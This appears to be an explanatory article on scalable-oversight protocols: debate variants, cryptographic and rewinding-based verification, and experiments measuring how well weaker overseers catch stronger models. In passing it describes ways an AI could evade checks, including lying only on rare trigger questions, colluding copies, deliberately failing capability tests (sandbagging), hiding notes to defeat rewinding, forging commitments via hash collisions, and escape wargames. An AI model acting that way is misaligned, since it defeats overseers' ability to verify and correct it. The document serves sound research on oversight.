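Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 20 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One subclaim is false, but neither side knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. Each subclaim then has a 95 percent chance of being true, and the drawn answers always contain one "false", which agrees with Bob's view that the original claim is false.

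Alice now has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's 95 percent is too low or too high. If Alice says it is too low and a person then judges the subclaim, Alice gains 0.05 in 95 percent of cases and loses 0.95 in the other 5 percent, which averages to zero. Saying it is too high also gains nothing on average. Alice could gain on average only by knowing more than Bob about where the error is, and in an obfuscated argument Alice doesn't.

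An honest Alice has to be able to win as well. Suppose that Bob dishonestly gives a true claim a low probability. To stay consistent, Bob must also give some of the subclaims probabilities that are too low, but he can spread the error over many of them. If a proof has 100 steps and fails if any one of them fails, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and give each a 1 percent chance of being the one. Bob can then claim that the conclusion is certainly false, even though the estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point.

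The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities can change the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. For a conclusion that depends on what the majority of studies show, when two thirds of them support it, ρ is about 4. If Bob understates the probability of that conclusion by 80 points, at least one study's probability must be off by about 20 points. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ in each round, so Alice can recover more from this smaller error than Bob gained from the original lie.

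Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability only so that an honest Alice can win. If a dishonest Alice gives an unstable argument, Bob can still defeat it. Without stability, the judge may fail to learn something true, but training does not start to reward lies. An exception is an argument made stable by a vote over many pieces of evidence. The evidence must then be independent, and the protocol doesn't check this. For example, ten studies that use the same faulty dataset could look like ten independent reasons to believe a false claim.

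### How much more does the estimator need?

The theorem measures Bob's computation relative to Alice's. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold Alice's average reward to at most

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where d is the number of rounds and η is a margin of error that the designers choose. An honest Alice with stable arguments earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so lying on a tenth of the questions costs about a tenth of the reward. For questions of length n, Bob needs a circuit whose size is proportional to at most

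q × 2³ᑫ × n × d² / η².

Every part of this circuit may run Alice's strategy. If q is constant and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of n, Bob's computation is comparable to Alice's in the sense that it is larger by a factor of at most a fixed power of n. If Bob had to locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument, he might need exponentially more computation than Alice.

The factor can still be very large. With five subclaims per round, 2³ᑫ is 32,768, and with ten it is about a billion. The margin η must also be small compared with Alice's reward. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, her reward is 1/256. For a 1 percent drop in accuracy to be noticeable, η has to be below 1/25,600, which makes 1/η² more than 600 million. These are upper limits from the proof, and training might find a Bob that needs much less compute.

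The proof does not supply a practical way of finding Bob either. It starts with equal probabilities for all possible answers, looks for a test that Alice could use to distinguish these probabilities from the truth, adjusts the probabilities, and repeats until no such test works. Bob's circuit is small because the number of adjustments is small. But each adjustment requires the true answers, which take exponential computation to find. Developers would have to rely on ordinary training to find a similar Bob.

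The correction of July 2026 changed what counts as a stable argument. The 2025 version considered only cases in which every one of Bob's probabilities was nearly right, whatever answers came before it, and required errors to shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion. This left out a simple type of lie, in which Bob says there is a 5 percent chance that all the subclaims are false and a 95 percent chance that all are true. Each subclaim's overall probability is then off by five points, and so is the conclusion's, so the error has not shrunk. But the old condition did not cover this case, because once the first subclaim comes out false, Bob gives the second no chance of being true, and that probability is not nearly right.

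The corrected version measures errors in each subclaim's overall probability and allows them to grow by a factor of ρ, so an honest Alice's guaranteed reward now falls as ρ and the number of rounds increase. In the earlier theorem, it was roughly 1/n. Bob's circuit is also larger, because the earlier factor of 2²ᑫ is now 2³ᑫ. With ten subclaims, it is about a thousand times as large. The main conclusion is still that an estimator whose computation is comparable in this sense can defeat obfuscated arguments.

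### An honest opponent who only has to sample

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same stable arguments that requires much less of Bob. In each round, Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ from the structure of the argument and Alice's stated answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

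Suppose a claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so Alice has lied about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could have changed the result, and Bob would have had a one-in-50 chance of finding it. The limit on ρ rules out arguments like this second one.

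Over d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is one in 64, and after 300 repetitions the chance of catching Alice at least once is about 99 percent. Checking every endpoint of the argument would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgements. The prover-estimator theorem is no practical help here, because with 99 subclaims the factor 2³ᑫ is about 10⁸⁹.

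Bob can beat a much stronger Alice if he understands how the subclaims support the conclusion, because he never has to work out which of her answers are wrong. This guarantee holds for every individual question and every strategy Alice might use, so her computing power may be unbounded. An honest Alice needs only enough computation to split up the problem and answer the subclaims, and she always wins, even against an unbounded Bob.

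Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it can only ask for human judgements and cannot look inside the process that produces them. If ρ is at least 4 in every round of a three-round argument, Bob and the judge together need on the order of 64 judgements, including those Bob predicts. Such protocols still cannot handle a proof in which every step matters, because ρ is then as large as the number of steps. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might exploit limits on what Alice can compute, but they do not have one.

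### When are two debaters comparable?

The main protocols differ in what they assume about each side:

| Protocol | Honest side | Dishonest side | Judge | Claims an honest Alice can defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate, 2018 | Unbounded | Unbounded | Polynomial time | Any true answer to a problem in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Polynomial time | Unbounded | A number of human judgements that does not grow with the argument | Those with a human-checkable argument that Alice can write out |
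| Prover-estimator debate, 2025–26 | Alice can answer the subclaims; Bob has polynomially more computation than Alice | Bob may be unbounded; Alice's computation sets how much Bob needs | A human judgement of the final subclaim | Those with a stable argument |
| October 2026 protocol | Alice can answer the subclaims; Bob can calculate ρ and sample | Unbounded | One human judgement per run, with about ρᵈ runs | Those with a stable argument |

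Only prover-estimator debate makes the honest side's needs depend on the opponent's computing power, and only when Bob is honest and Alice is not. If the theorem requires Bob to have 10,000 times Alice's computation, and Alice uses a million steps, then Bob needs 10¹⁰ steps for the guarantee to apply. If Alice then gets ten times as many steps and Bob's budget stays the same, the guarantee no longer applies. The overseers therefore have to know roughly how much computation went into Alice's side, which a stronger guarantee, against an unbounded Alice, would not require.

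The assumption is most reasonable when both debaters are copies of one model. Irving and colleagues proposed training by *self-play*, in which a system improves by competing against itself, as AlphaZero did in Go. If the breaker then responds in the usual way, by assuming a larger model, both debaters become stronger. The gap between the debaters and the judge still widens, but all these protocols allow for a weak judge. The builder decides how much computation each debater gets, so the remaining limit is the cost of giving Bob more than Alice.

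Two copies of the same model can still be unequally matched. If Alice works on an answer for a week and Bob has a minute to respond, Alice uses far more computation even though they have the same parameters. Alice may also have information that Bob lacks, such as the prime factors of a number that the argument depends on. The theorem avoids this problem by letting Bob run Alice's strategy, including anything Alice has stored. In practice, developers would have to give Bob access to Alice's reasoning and earlier work, or at least to the same information.

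Training also has to treat the two sides differently. Bob's guarantee holds only once Alice's strategy is fixed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to Bob for every update to Alice. Otherwise Alice may benefit from a new kind of lie before Bob has learned to respond. Irving and colleagues had already described a similar cycle, in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer practice it, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable under the October protocol because honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

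Prover-estimator debate also guarantees honesty only on average over the questions used in training. A model that lies only when a question contains the factors of RSA-2048 could still earn almost the full reward. The October guarantee covers such questions too, as long as Bob follows the protocol. But if Bob is a copy of Alice, the same factors could make Bob stop objecting, and giving Bob more computing power would not prevent that.

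## What is gained by assuming the model cannot break cryptography?

Debate works only if one of the two AI systems argues honestly, and two copies of the same model could both stop doing so at the same time. The protocols of Chen and colleagues use a single untrusted model instead. If the verifier can assume that this model cannot break a certain kind of cryptography, the verifier needs far fewer messages than it would against a model with unlimited computing power. For many tasks, it also needs fewer answers from people.

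### Proofs and arguments

In an *interactive proof*, a prover and a verifier exchange messages, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. An honest prover with a true claim must always succeed. A prover with a false claim must almost always fail, whatever it does:

for every false claim x and every prover P, Pr(the verifier accepts x from P) ≤ δ.

The probability comes from the verifier's random choices, and δ is a small number that the designers choose. The condition is called *statistical soundness* because it covers every prover, including those with unlimited computing power.

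An *interactive argument* has the same conditions, except that the second applies only to provers limited to polynomial time. This weaker condition is called *computational soundness*. A way of cheating may exist, but no such prover can feasibly find it. The verifier's chance of accepting a false claim therefore depends on how long the prover can compute.

Suppose a model writes the answers to 10,000 questions on paper, 1 percent of them wrong, and locks the paper in a drawer. A verifier who checks 200 answers at random has about a 13 percent chance of missing every mistake. Unlimited computing power does not improve the model's odds, because the model can no longer change the answers. But if the model keeps the answers in memory and supplies them on request, it can wait until the verifier has chosen which 200 to check and give correct answers to those. The verifier needs a digital equivalent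 of the drawer, and cryptography provides one that takes little computing power.

In both kinds of protocol, the honest model needs only polynomial time, unlike the honest debater in the original debate theorem.

### Tasks that tolerate some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues represent the task as a circuit, a fixed network of simple logical operations called gates. Some gates query an oracle, for example by asking a person whether one passage of a contract is sound. The circuit's *depth* D is the length of its longest chain of gates. The queries are arranged in d levels, and each may depend only on answers from earlier levels. If a reviewer must decide which country's law applies before judging each passage, d is 2.

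The model claims that the circuit accepts a particular input. The verifier could run the circuit to check this, but then people would have to answer every question in it. For some circuits this is unavoidable. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-model protocol can quickly check every computation that uses an oracle.

Assuming that the model cannot break cryptography does not make every task checkable, because in some tasks every human judgment matters. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 10,000 passages are sound, and one is not. A person who reads 100 passages chosen at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the bad one. No calculation can establish what the person would have thought of the other 9,900, because human judgment is a black box in this setting. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) points out that the impossibility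 of checking such tasks from a few human judgments holds even if the cheating model is limited to polynomial time.

Chen and colleagues restrict themselves to *robust* computations. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. When there are several levels, the definition allows for knock-on effects:

1. Change some of the answers at the first level.
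2. Work out which questions the circuit would then ask at the second level, and find the true answers to those.
3. Change some of these answers too, and continue to the last level.

The result must stay the same as long as the changes add up to no more than a share ε of all the answers.

A contract review is robust in this sense if it accepts contracts in which at least 90 percent of passages are sound, and no contract it handles falls within two percentage points of that threshold. Changing 1 percent of the answers then cannot reverse the verdict. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a verdict that depends on every answer being right means little. They suggest making other tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority view.

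Simple repetition helps little, though. Suppose that all 40 passages of a short contract must be sound, and five people judge each one. One percent of the 200 answers is two, and overturning a majority takes three changed answers, so the verdict is robust for ε = 0.01. With 100 passages, 1 percent of the answers is five, which is enough to overturn the majority on one passage and reverse the verdict. Adding more judges per passage does not help, because the number of permitted changes grows as fast as the number needed to overturn a majority. The method works only for fewer than about 50 passages, which one person could read directly with less effort than the protocol takes. A cleverer form of redundancy might do better, but Chen and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

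### A commitment that takes 256 bits

The digital drawer in the second protocol is a *hash tree*, built with a hash function whose outputs are, say, 256 bits long. The function has to be *collision-resistant*, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs.

Suppose a model commits to eight answers. It hashes them in pairs to get four strings, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes these two to get one. The model sends this last string, the *root*, to the verifier. To reveal the third answer later, the model sends that answer along with the fourth answer, the hash of the first two answers and the hash of the last four. The verifier recomputes the three hashes on the path from the third answer to the top and compares the result with the root. For about a million answers, the root is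 still 256 bits long, and the model sends only 20 extra values with each answer it reveals.

The whole exchange goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a suitable family.
2. The model runs the circuit, lists every question with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree built from the list.
3. The model proves that it knows a list that matches the root and leads the circuit to accept. It does this with a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, which also relies on collision-resistant hashing and requires very little reading by the verifier.
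4. The verifier chooses 2/ε positions at random, and the model reveals the question and answer at each.
5. The verifier checks these against the root and puts the same questions to a person. It accepts only if every answer agrees.

Step 3 shows that the verdict follows from the listed answers and that each question follows from the answers before it. Step 5 is necessary because step 3 does not show that people would really give those answers. If the verdict is false and the computation is ε-robust, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. For ε = 0.01, the verifier checks 200 positions and is at least as likely to find a wrong answer as in the drawer example.

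A cheating model could avoid detection by replacing a wrong answer after the verifier asks for it. The replacement has to produce the same root, so two different inputs somewhere on the path must have the same hash. A model that could find such collisions quickly enough could prove its false verdict from a false list in step 3 and then reveal correct answers in step 4. Finding a collision by trying random inputs takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for a 256-bit hash function, which would take nearly 800 times the age of the universe at a billion billion attempts a second. A model with unlimited computing power would still succeed, as would one that knew a fast method for finding collisions.

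### How much the assumption saves

To handle a model with unlimited computing power, Chen and colleagues replace the hash tree with checksums taken from error-correcting codes. The model sends one checksum for the answers at each level. Among all the lists that differ from a given list in only a few places, at most one matches the checksum, no matter how much computing power the model has. But a very different list might also match, and the verifier has to rule this out by other means.

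The protocol does so by working backwards. The model first proves that the verdict follows from answers that match the checksums. During this proof, the verifier requests a few of the answers and has a person confirm them. The questions behind those answers depended on earlier levels, so the model must then prove that they were the right questions. That proof requires more answers from earlier levels, and the process repeats until it reaches the first level. Each proof takes about D rounds of messages.

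The table compares the two protocols for a circuit with a million questions in ten levels, a depth of 1,000 and an input of 10,000 bits, with ε = 0.01. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the overhead of the cryptography.

| | Proof with checksums | Argument with a hash tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating model | Unbounded | Polynomial time |
| Questions people answer | d/ε = 1,000 | 1/ε = 100 |
| Rounds of messages | d × D = 10,000 | A constant number |
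| Verifier's computation | About 100 million steps | About 10,000 steps |

With either protocol, people avoid having to give most of the million answers. Without the cryptographic assumption, they have to answer ten times as many questions as with it, and exchanging the messages would take nearly three hours at one round per second. If the circuit has only one level, both protocols need about 100 questions, and the assumption reduces only the number of rounds and the amount of computation.

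Running the circuit itself may take fewer steps than the verifier's 100 million, if someone supplied all the human answers. In that case the first protocol saves human attention but no computing time.

These figures are for a single run with a modest guarantee. The hash-tree protocol may accept a false claim up to half the time, so the verifier would need 20 runs, and 20 times as many questions, to reduce the chance to about one in a million. The checksum protocol also needs about 20 times as many questions for the same guarantee, so its disadvantage stays roughly the same.

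With a stronger assumption, one question can be enough. Chen and colleagues show this for an oracle that can be written as a polynomial of limited degree, such as a suitably encoded database. The model commits to one polynomial for the questions and another for the answers. If the answers are wrong, the second polynomial differs from the correct one. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the verifier checks one random point. This method does not require robustness, but the commitment relies on the assumption that a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard to solve. The random point usually does not correspond to any ordinary question, so a person cannot judge the value there, although a computer can look it up.

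All these protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation. An overseer can write one for a contract review, but nobody has one for determining, from what the predictor has computed, whether the SmartVault's diamond is still in place. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem tasks that people do not know how to do.

### Rewinding and signatures

Two papers from October 2026 make different assumptions about the cheating model. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) allows it unlimited computing power but no memory of earlier questions. The overseers run the model on their own machines, so they can save and restore its state. The verifier lets the model compute its full list of answers, saves that state, and asks for one answer. The verifier then restores the saved state and asks for another. The model has no record of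 which other answers the verifier has seen, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit them.

The protection works because the model lacks information, like the two suspects in separate rooms. It needs no cryptography, the number of questions is again about 1/ε, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size. After a one-time preparation for each circuit, the verifier's running time depends on the circuit's size only through logarithmic factors. But the guarantee fails if the model can store a note anywhere that the overseers do not rewind, as an AI agent could if it had access to the internet or to a file on another computer.

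Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on circuits with up to 67 million questions, using a small image classifier in place of a person. The verifier asked a median of about 76 questions and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false claim. For circuits with more than about seven million questions, checking took less time than running the circuit, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. For a task with ε = 0.01, the verifier would have to sample about 2,800 answers to be equally sure.

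Chiesa and colleagues assume that a cheating model is limited to polynomial time. In their protocol, the oracle signs every answer digitally, and a model without the secret signing key cannot feasibly forge a signature. The verifier therefore no longer has to sample answers, and the computation does not have to be robust. The only hardness assumption is that collision-resistant hash functions exist. The protocol also keeps the underlying data secret. For example, an employer could confirm that an employee is fit for work without seeing the medical records.

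The signatures shift the work to whoever provides them. In the contract example, a person would have to judge and sign all 10,000 passages, because the model could not replace those judgments with its own predictions of them. Requiring signatures therefore works better when the signer is a database or a laboratory instrument than when it is a reviewer with little time.

Cryptography can also work against overseers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under a cryptographic assumption that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The theorem about undetectable backdoors also depends on cryptographic assumptions. If these assumptions were false, overseers could no longer rely on the hash tree, but the proofs that certain defences are impossible would no longer hold either.

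### Weaknesses in codes that people already use

Nobody has proved that any hash function is collision-resistant. Cryptographers trust a function because many capable people have tried and failed to break it. Researchers now also use AI models in these attempts.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected a system in use at the time. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that the HAWK attack is easy to confirm because it runs in a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme and anyone can see whether it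 recovers the keys. A small speed-up, such as the one against AES, is harder to confirm because experts have to check the reasoning.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026 concern cryptography that is in use. The companies had reported them to the US government and said they were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

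The companies have not named the affected algorithms, and public accounts differ. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites a Financial Times statement that the discovery does not affect RSA, the encryption method based on factoring. If so, RSA-2048 is not broken, and a model waiting for its factors would not yet have them. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the discovery, more cautiously advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main basis of today's public-key encryption (quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026). His advice concerns which systems to replace and does not show that anyone has factored RSA-2048.

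There are some reasons to think hash trees are safe. The companies say the post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rely on different mathematics. One of these standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely from hash functions, although it does not need exactly the same property as a hash tree. Wang points out that the National Security Agency still permits the strongest algorithms on its 2015 list where post-quantum ones are unavailable, and that list includes a hash function, SHA-384.

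The lattice problem behind the one-question protocol belongs to the same family as the problems behind several of the post-quantum standards. Wang mentions a separate quantum attack on lattice cryptography from the same week and calls it "galactic", meaning it would be faster than known methods only on impractically large problems. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings are also unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices.

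For someone designing a check on AI, the more serious concern is that the December weaknesses were found in tests of unreleased models, the kind of system that a single-model protocol would have to check. Computational soundness depends on what the prover can do, not on what cryptographers have published. A model might find a way to produce collisions in a hash function before its overseers learn that one exists, and every check based on that function would still appear to work normally. Wang suspects that the NSA knew of a weakness in elliptic curves by 2015. This is speculation, but if it is right, millions of people went on trusting elliptic-curve cryptography for a decade after someone had learned how to attack it.

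Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and say they are adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks. These tests would reveal an ordinary model's abilities, but a misaligned model could deliberately fail them to save an attack for later.

The cryptography in an interactive argument doesn't need to stay secure for as long as encryption does. An encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades, and according to the NSA notice that Tsai quotes, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt once they can. A hash tree only has to stay secure until the verifier finishes checking, because a model that learns to find collisions next year cannot change the answers it revealed today.

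### One broken scheme or all of them

If a single hash function fails, the builder can replace it. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the trade journalist Greg Otto draws a similar lesson from the December findings, that readiness means being able to switch algorithms quickly rather than trusting any one of them. The builder can also prepare for an unnoticed failure by using two unrelated hash functions at every point in the tree and writing their outputs side by side. To change an answer, the model would then have to find two inputs that collide under both functions at once. This doubles the length of the hashes, and the tree stays secure as long as either function does.

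This does not help if the failures have a common cause. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a conjecture from 1999 that many other results in computer science relied on. It concerns logic puzzles in which each condition involves at most three yes-or-no variables. The conjecture held that the time needed to solve the hardest ones grows exponentially with the number of variables. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every combination only for puzzles with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Searching for a collision in a current hash function takes far fewer than a billion variables when written as such a puzzle, so the algorithm is no use for breaking a hash tree.

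Guan and colleagues note that later work builds on the refutation to obtain a *subexponential* algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve encryption. The number of steps such an algorithm takes grows more slowly than exponentially, but may still grow much faster than polynomially. For example, 2 to the power √n is subexponential, and for n = 10,000 it comes to about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹⁰ for 2ⁿ and 10¹² for n³. They cite the refutation and the later work as a reason to prefer oversight that needs no cryptographic assumptions.

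Green considers two ways many schemes could fail together. AI might undermine all the hard problems cryptographers rely on, or the world might turn out to be what the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo called Minicrypt. In Minicrypt, some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but public-key encryption is impossible, so two strangers could not agree on a secret over a public line. Hash trees might survive there because they do not use public-key encryption. Apart from these two possibilities, Green thinks this is a very good time for AI to become skilled at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing new ones.

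The assumption would fail most broadly if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether P = NP was still an open question in early December 2026. Checking that two inputs have the same hash is easy, so if P = NP, some polynomial-time method would find collisions in any family of hash functions. Limiting the model to polynomial time would then not protect the hash-tree protocol in theory, though the method might be too slow to matter in practice.

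A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that the model cannot break cryptography. It would show that some problems are hard in the worst case, while a hash tree needs collisions to be hard to find for almost every randomly chosen function in the family. It also would not show that one particular 256-bit function is secure, since that function has a fixed size and might have a flaw of its own.

A builder who uses a hash tree therefore has to state its security as an assumption about the world. If no hash function is secure, the overseers can still use the checksum protocol, which is less efficient, or rewind the model, if they are sure it has nowhere to store information that would survive the rewind.

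## How large are the gaps that have been measured?

Researchers seldom measure a compute gap in real systems directly. Most compare how well two models do at a task, and a few measure what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. These results come from particular models under particular conditions, and converting them into a ratio of computing power requires further assumptions.

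### Four games between attackers and guards

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in skill widens. They had language models play games in which one model, the Houdini, tries to get something past another, the Guard. They then gave each model two *Elo scores* per game, one for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and the chance that a Guard with score G beats a Houdini with score H is

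1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same score as the Houdini wins half the time, and one 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

The four games were:

- **Mafia:** One Houdini hides among five villagers, who discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to remove.
- **Debate:** Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers over three rounds. The Guard, who cannot see the source text, picks one.
- **Backdoor Code:** The Houdini hides a fault in a Python program. The program must still pass its original tests but give a wrong output on an input that the Houdini names. The Guard inspects the code five times and decides by majority.
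- **Wargames:** The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates five months of events and decides whether the AI escaped.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with this rating, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the supervised model were rated 400 points above its overseer.

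| Game | Effect of general ability on attackers | Effect of general ability on Guards | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improves them | Improves them more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Almost none | Improves them | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Improves them a lot | Almost none | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Almost none | Improves them | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guessed at random would be right 50 percent of the time.

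The estimates are for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of success. In an invented example, a game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage when both models have the same general rating, and each extra point of general rating adds one point of skill in either role. If the target is 400 points ahead of the first Guard, one step succeeds 50 percent of the time and two steps succeed 58 percent of the time. At 800 points ahead, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time, and the best plan, which has four steps, succeeds 33 percent of the time. Extra steps help, but the chance of success still falls as the gap widens.

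The 14 models in these experiments had ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so the percentages for a 400-point gap depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. Stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the Guard than those of weaker models.

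In Debate and Wargames, stronger attackers did hardly any better than weaker ones, so oversight depended mainly on the Guard's own ability. Two pairs of models with the same gap could therefore have very different results. The researchers prompted the models to act as attackers, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might do better.

### From rating points to computing power

A Chatbot Arena rating reflects which answers people prefer. It rises with a model's size, but also with better data and training. In Engels and colleagues' list, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 is almost nine times as large as the 8-billion-parameter version, and its rating is 55 points higher. Llama 3.3, a later model of the same size as the larger version, is rated another 48 points higher. Nobody can work out from the ratings alone how much more computing power a lead of 400 points represents.

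*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses a different Elo scale, on which an agent gains exactly 400 points if it uses extra computation to make ten times as many independent attempts at a task and keeps the best one. If one agent makes 10 attempts and an identical agent makes 100, each of the 110 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are 10 to 1 that the second agent made it. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. This assumes that the agent can recognise its best attempt.

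The conversion does not apply to Chatbot Arena, where people compare ordinary answers from different models. Engels and colleagues' results therefore measure a gap in skill, and the corresponding compute gap could be much larger or smaller than a factor of ten.

### Weak judges and stronger models

Debate experiments in 2024 often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues, for example, found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage they could not see. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and image problems, and found smaller gains when weak models judged stronger ones. Also in 2024, Kirchner and colleagues instead repeatedly trained the strong model to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate.

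*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests judges that can see the whole problem. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it, a second copy of that model reviews the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the strong model argues for its solution without a reviewer.

The researchers averaged each judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on incorrect ones, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. The table shows the share of problems each model solves alone and how many more points the judge scored with debate than with consultancy.

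| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Solved by stronger model | Solved by judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | None |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | None that was statistically significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14 points |
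| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 16 points |

The judges in the two logic pairs were furthest behind the models they judged, and they gained the most. A wider gap can make the answer harder to check and also make the reviewer more useful, so this result is consistent with the finding that oversight gets harder as the gap widens. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the reviewer was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the reviewer said. In the correct verdicts the researchers examined, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking 67 to 82 percent of the time without a reviewer, but only 16 to 31 percent of the time with one, when it tended to summarise the reviewer's objection instead of testing it.

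The open models' names give their parameter counts in billions. By that measure, Qwen3.5-122B is about three and a half times as large as its judge, and gpt-oss-120B is six times as large as its judge. In the third code pair, the ratio is almost nine. Only the pair with the smallest ratio benefited from debate. With only five pairs, the explanation about reviewers is still a hypothesis, but the results show that the size ratio alone does not determine whether a judge can cope.

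Extra computation alone did not replace the reviewer. The researchers ran two consultants instead of one in two code pairs, and the judge did not get the benefit that Qwen3.5-35B got from debate. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the reviewer's first comment.

These experiments measured how well a judge catches honest mistakes. Nobody told the strong model to defend an answer it believed was wrong, and the reviewer could agree or disagree. A model that tried to mislead the judge might choose answers much harder to check.

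People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments in which 507 people judged debates about scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Their accuracy rose from 41 percent before the debate to 58 percent afterwards. If debate had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3 percent of the time. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 51 to 58 percent, but the paper's statistical test does not support its claim that the benefit carried over (p = 1.0). In more than 40 experiments with weaker language models as judges, debate sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

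The gap in the human experiments is mainly in knowledge. A judge who had never heard of a discovery could learn about it from the debaters, but might not have worked it out by thinking for longer. Even after the debate, the judges were wrong about 40% of the time.

### Reasoning that leaves no written trace

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it. Models also compute internally between reading a question and writing the first word of a reply. Overseers cannot easily read this computation, so researchers have tried to measure how much a model can do with it.

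In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems immediately, with no written reasoning. He estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the best models' time horizon had been doubling every nine months. If that pace continued, it would reach almost nine minutes by December 2026.

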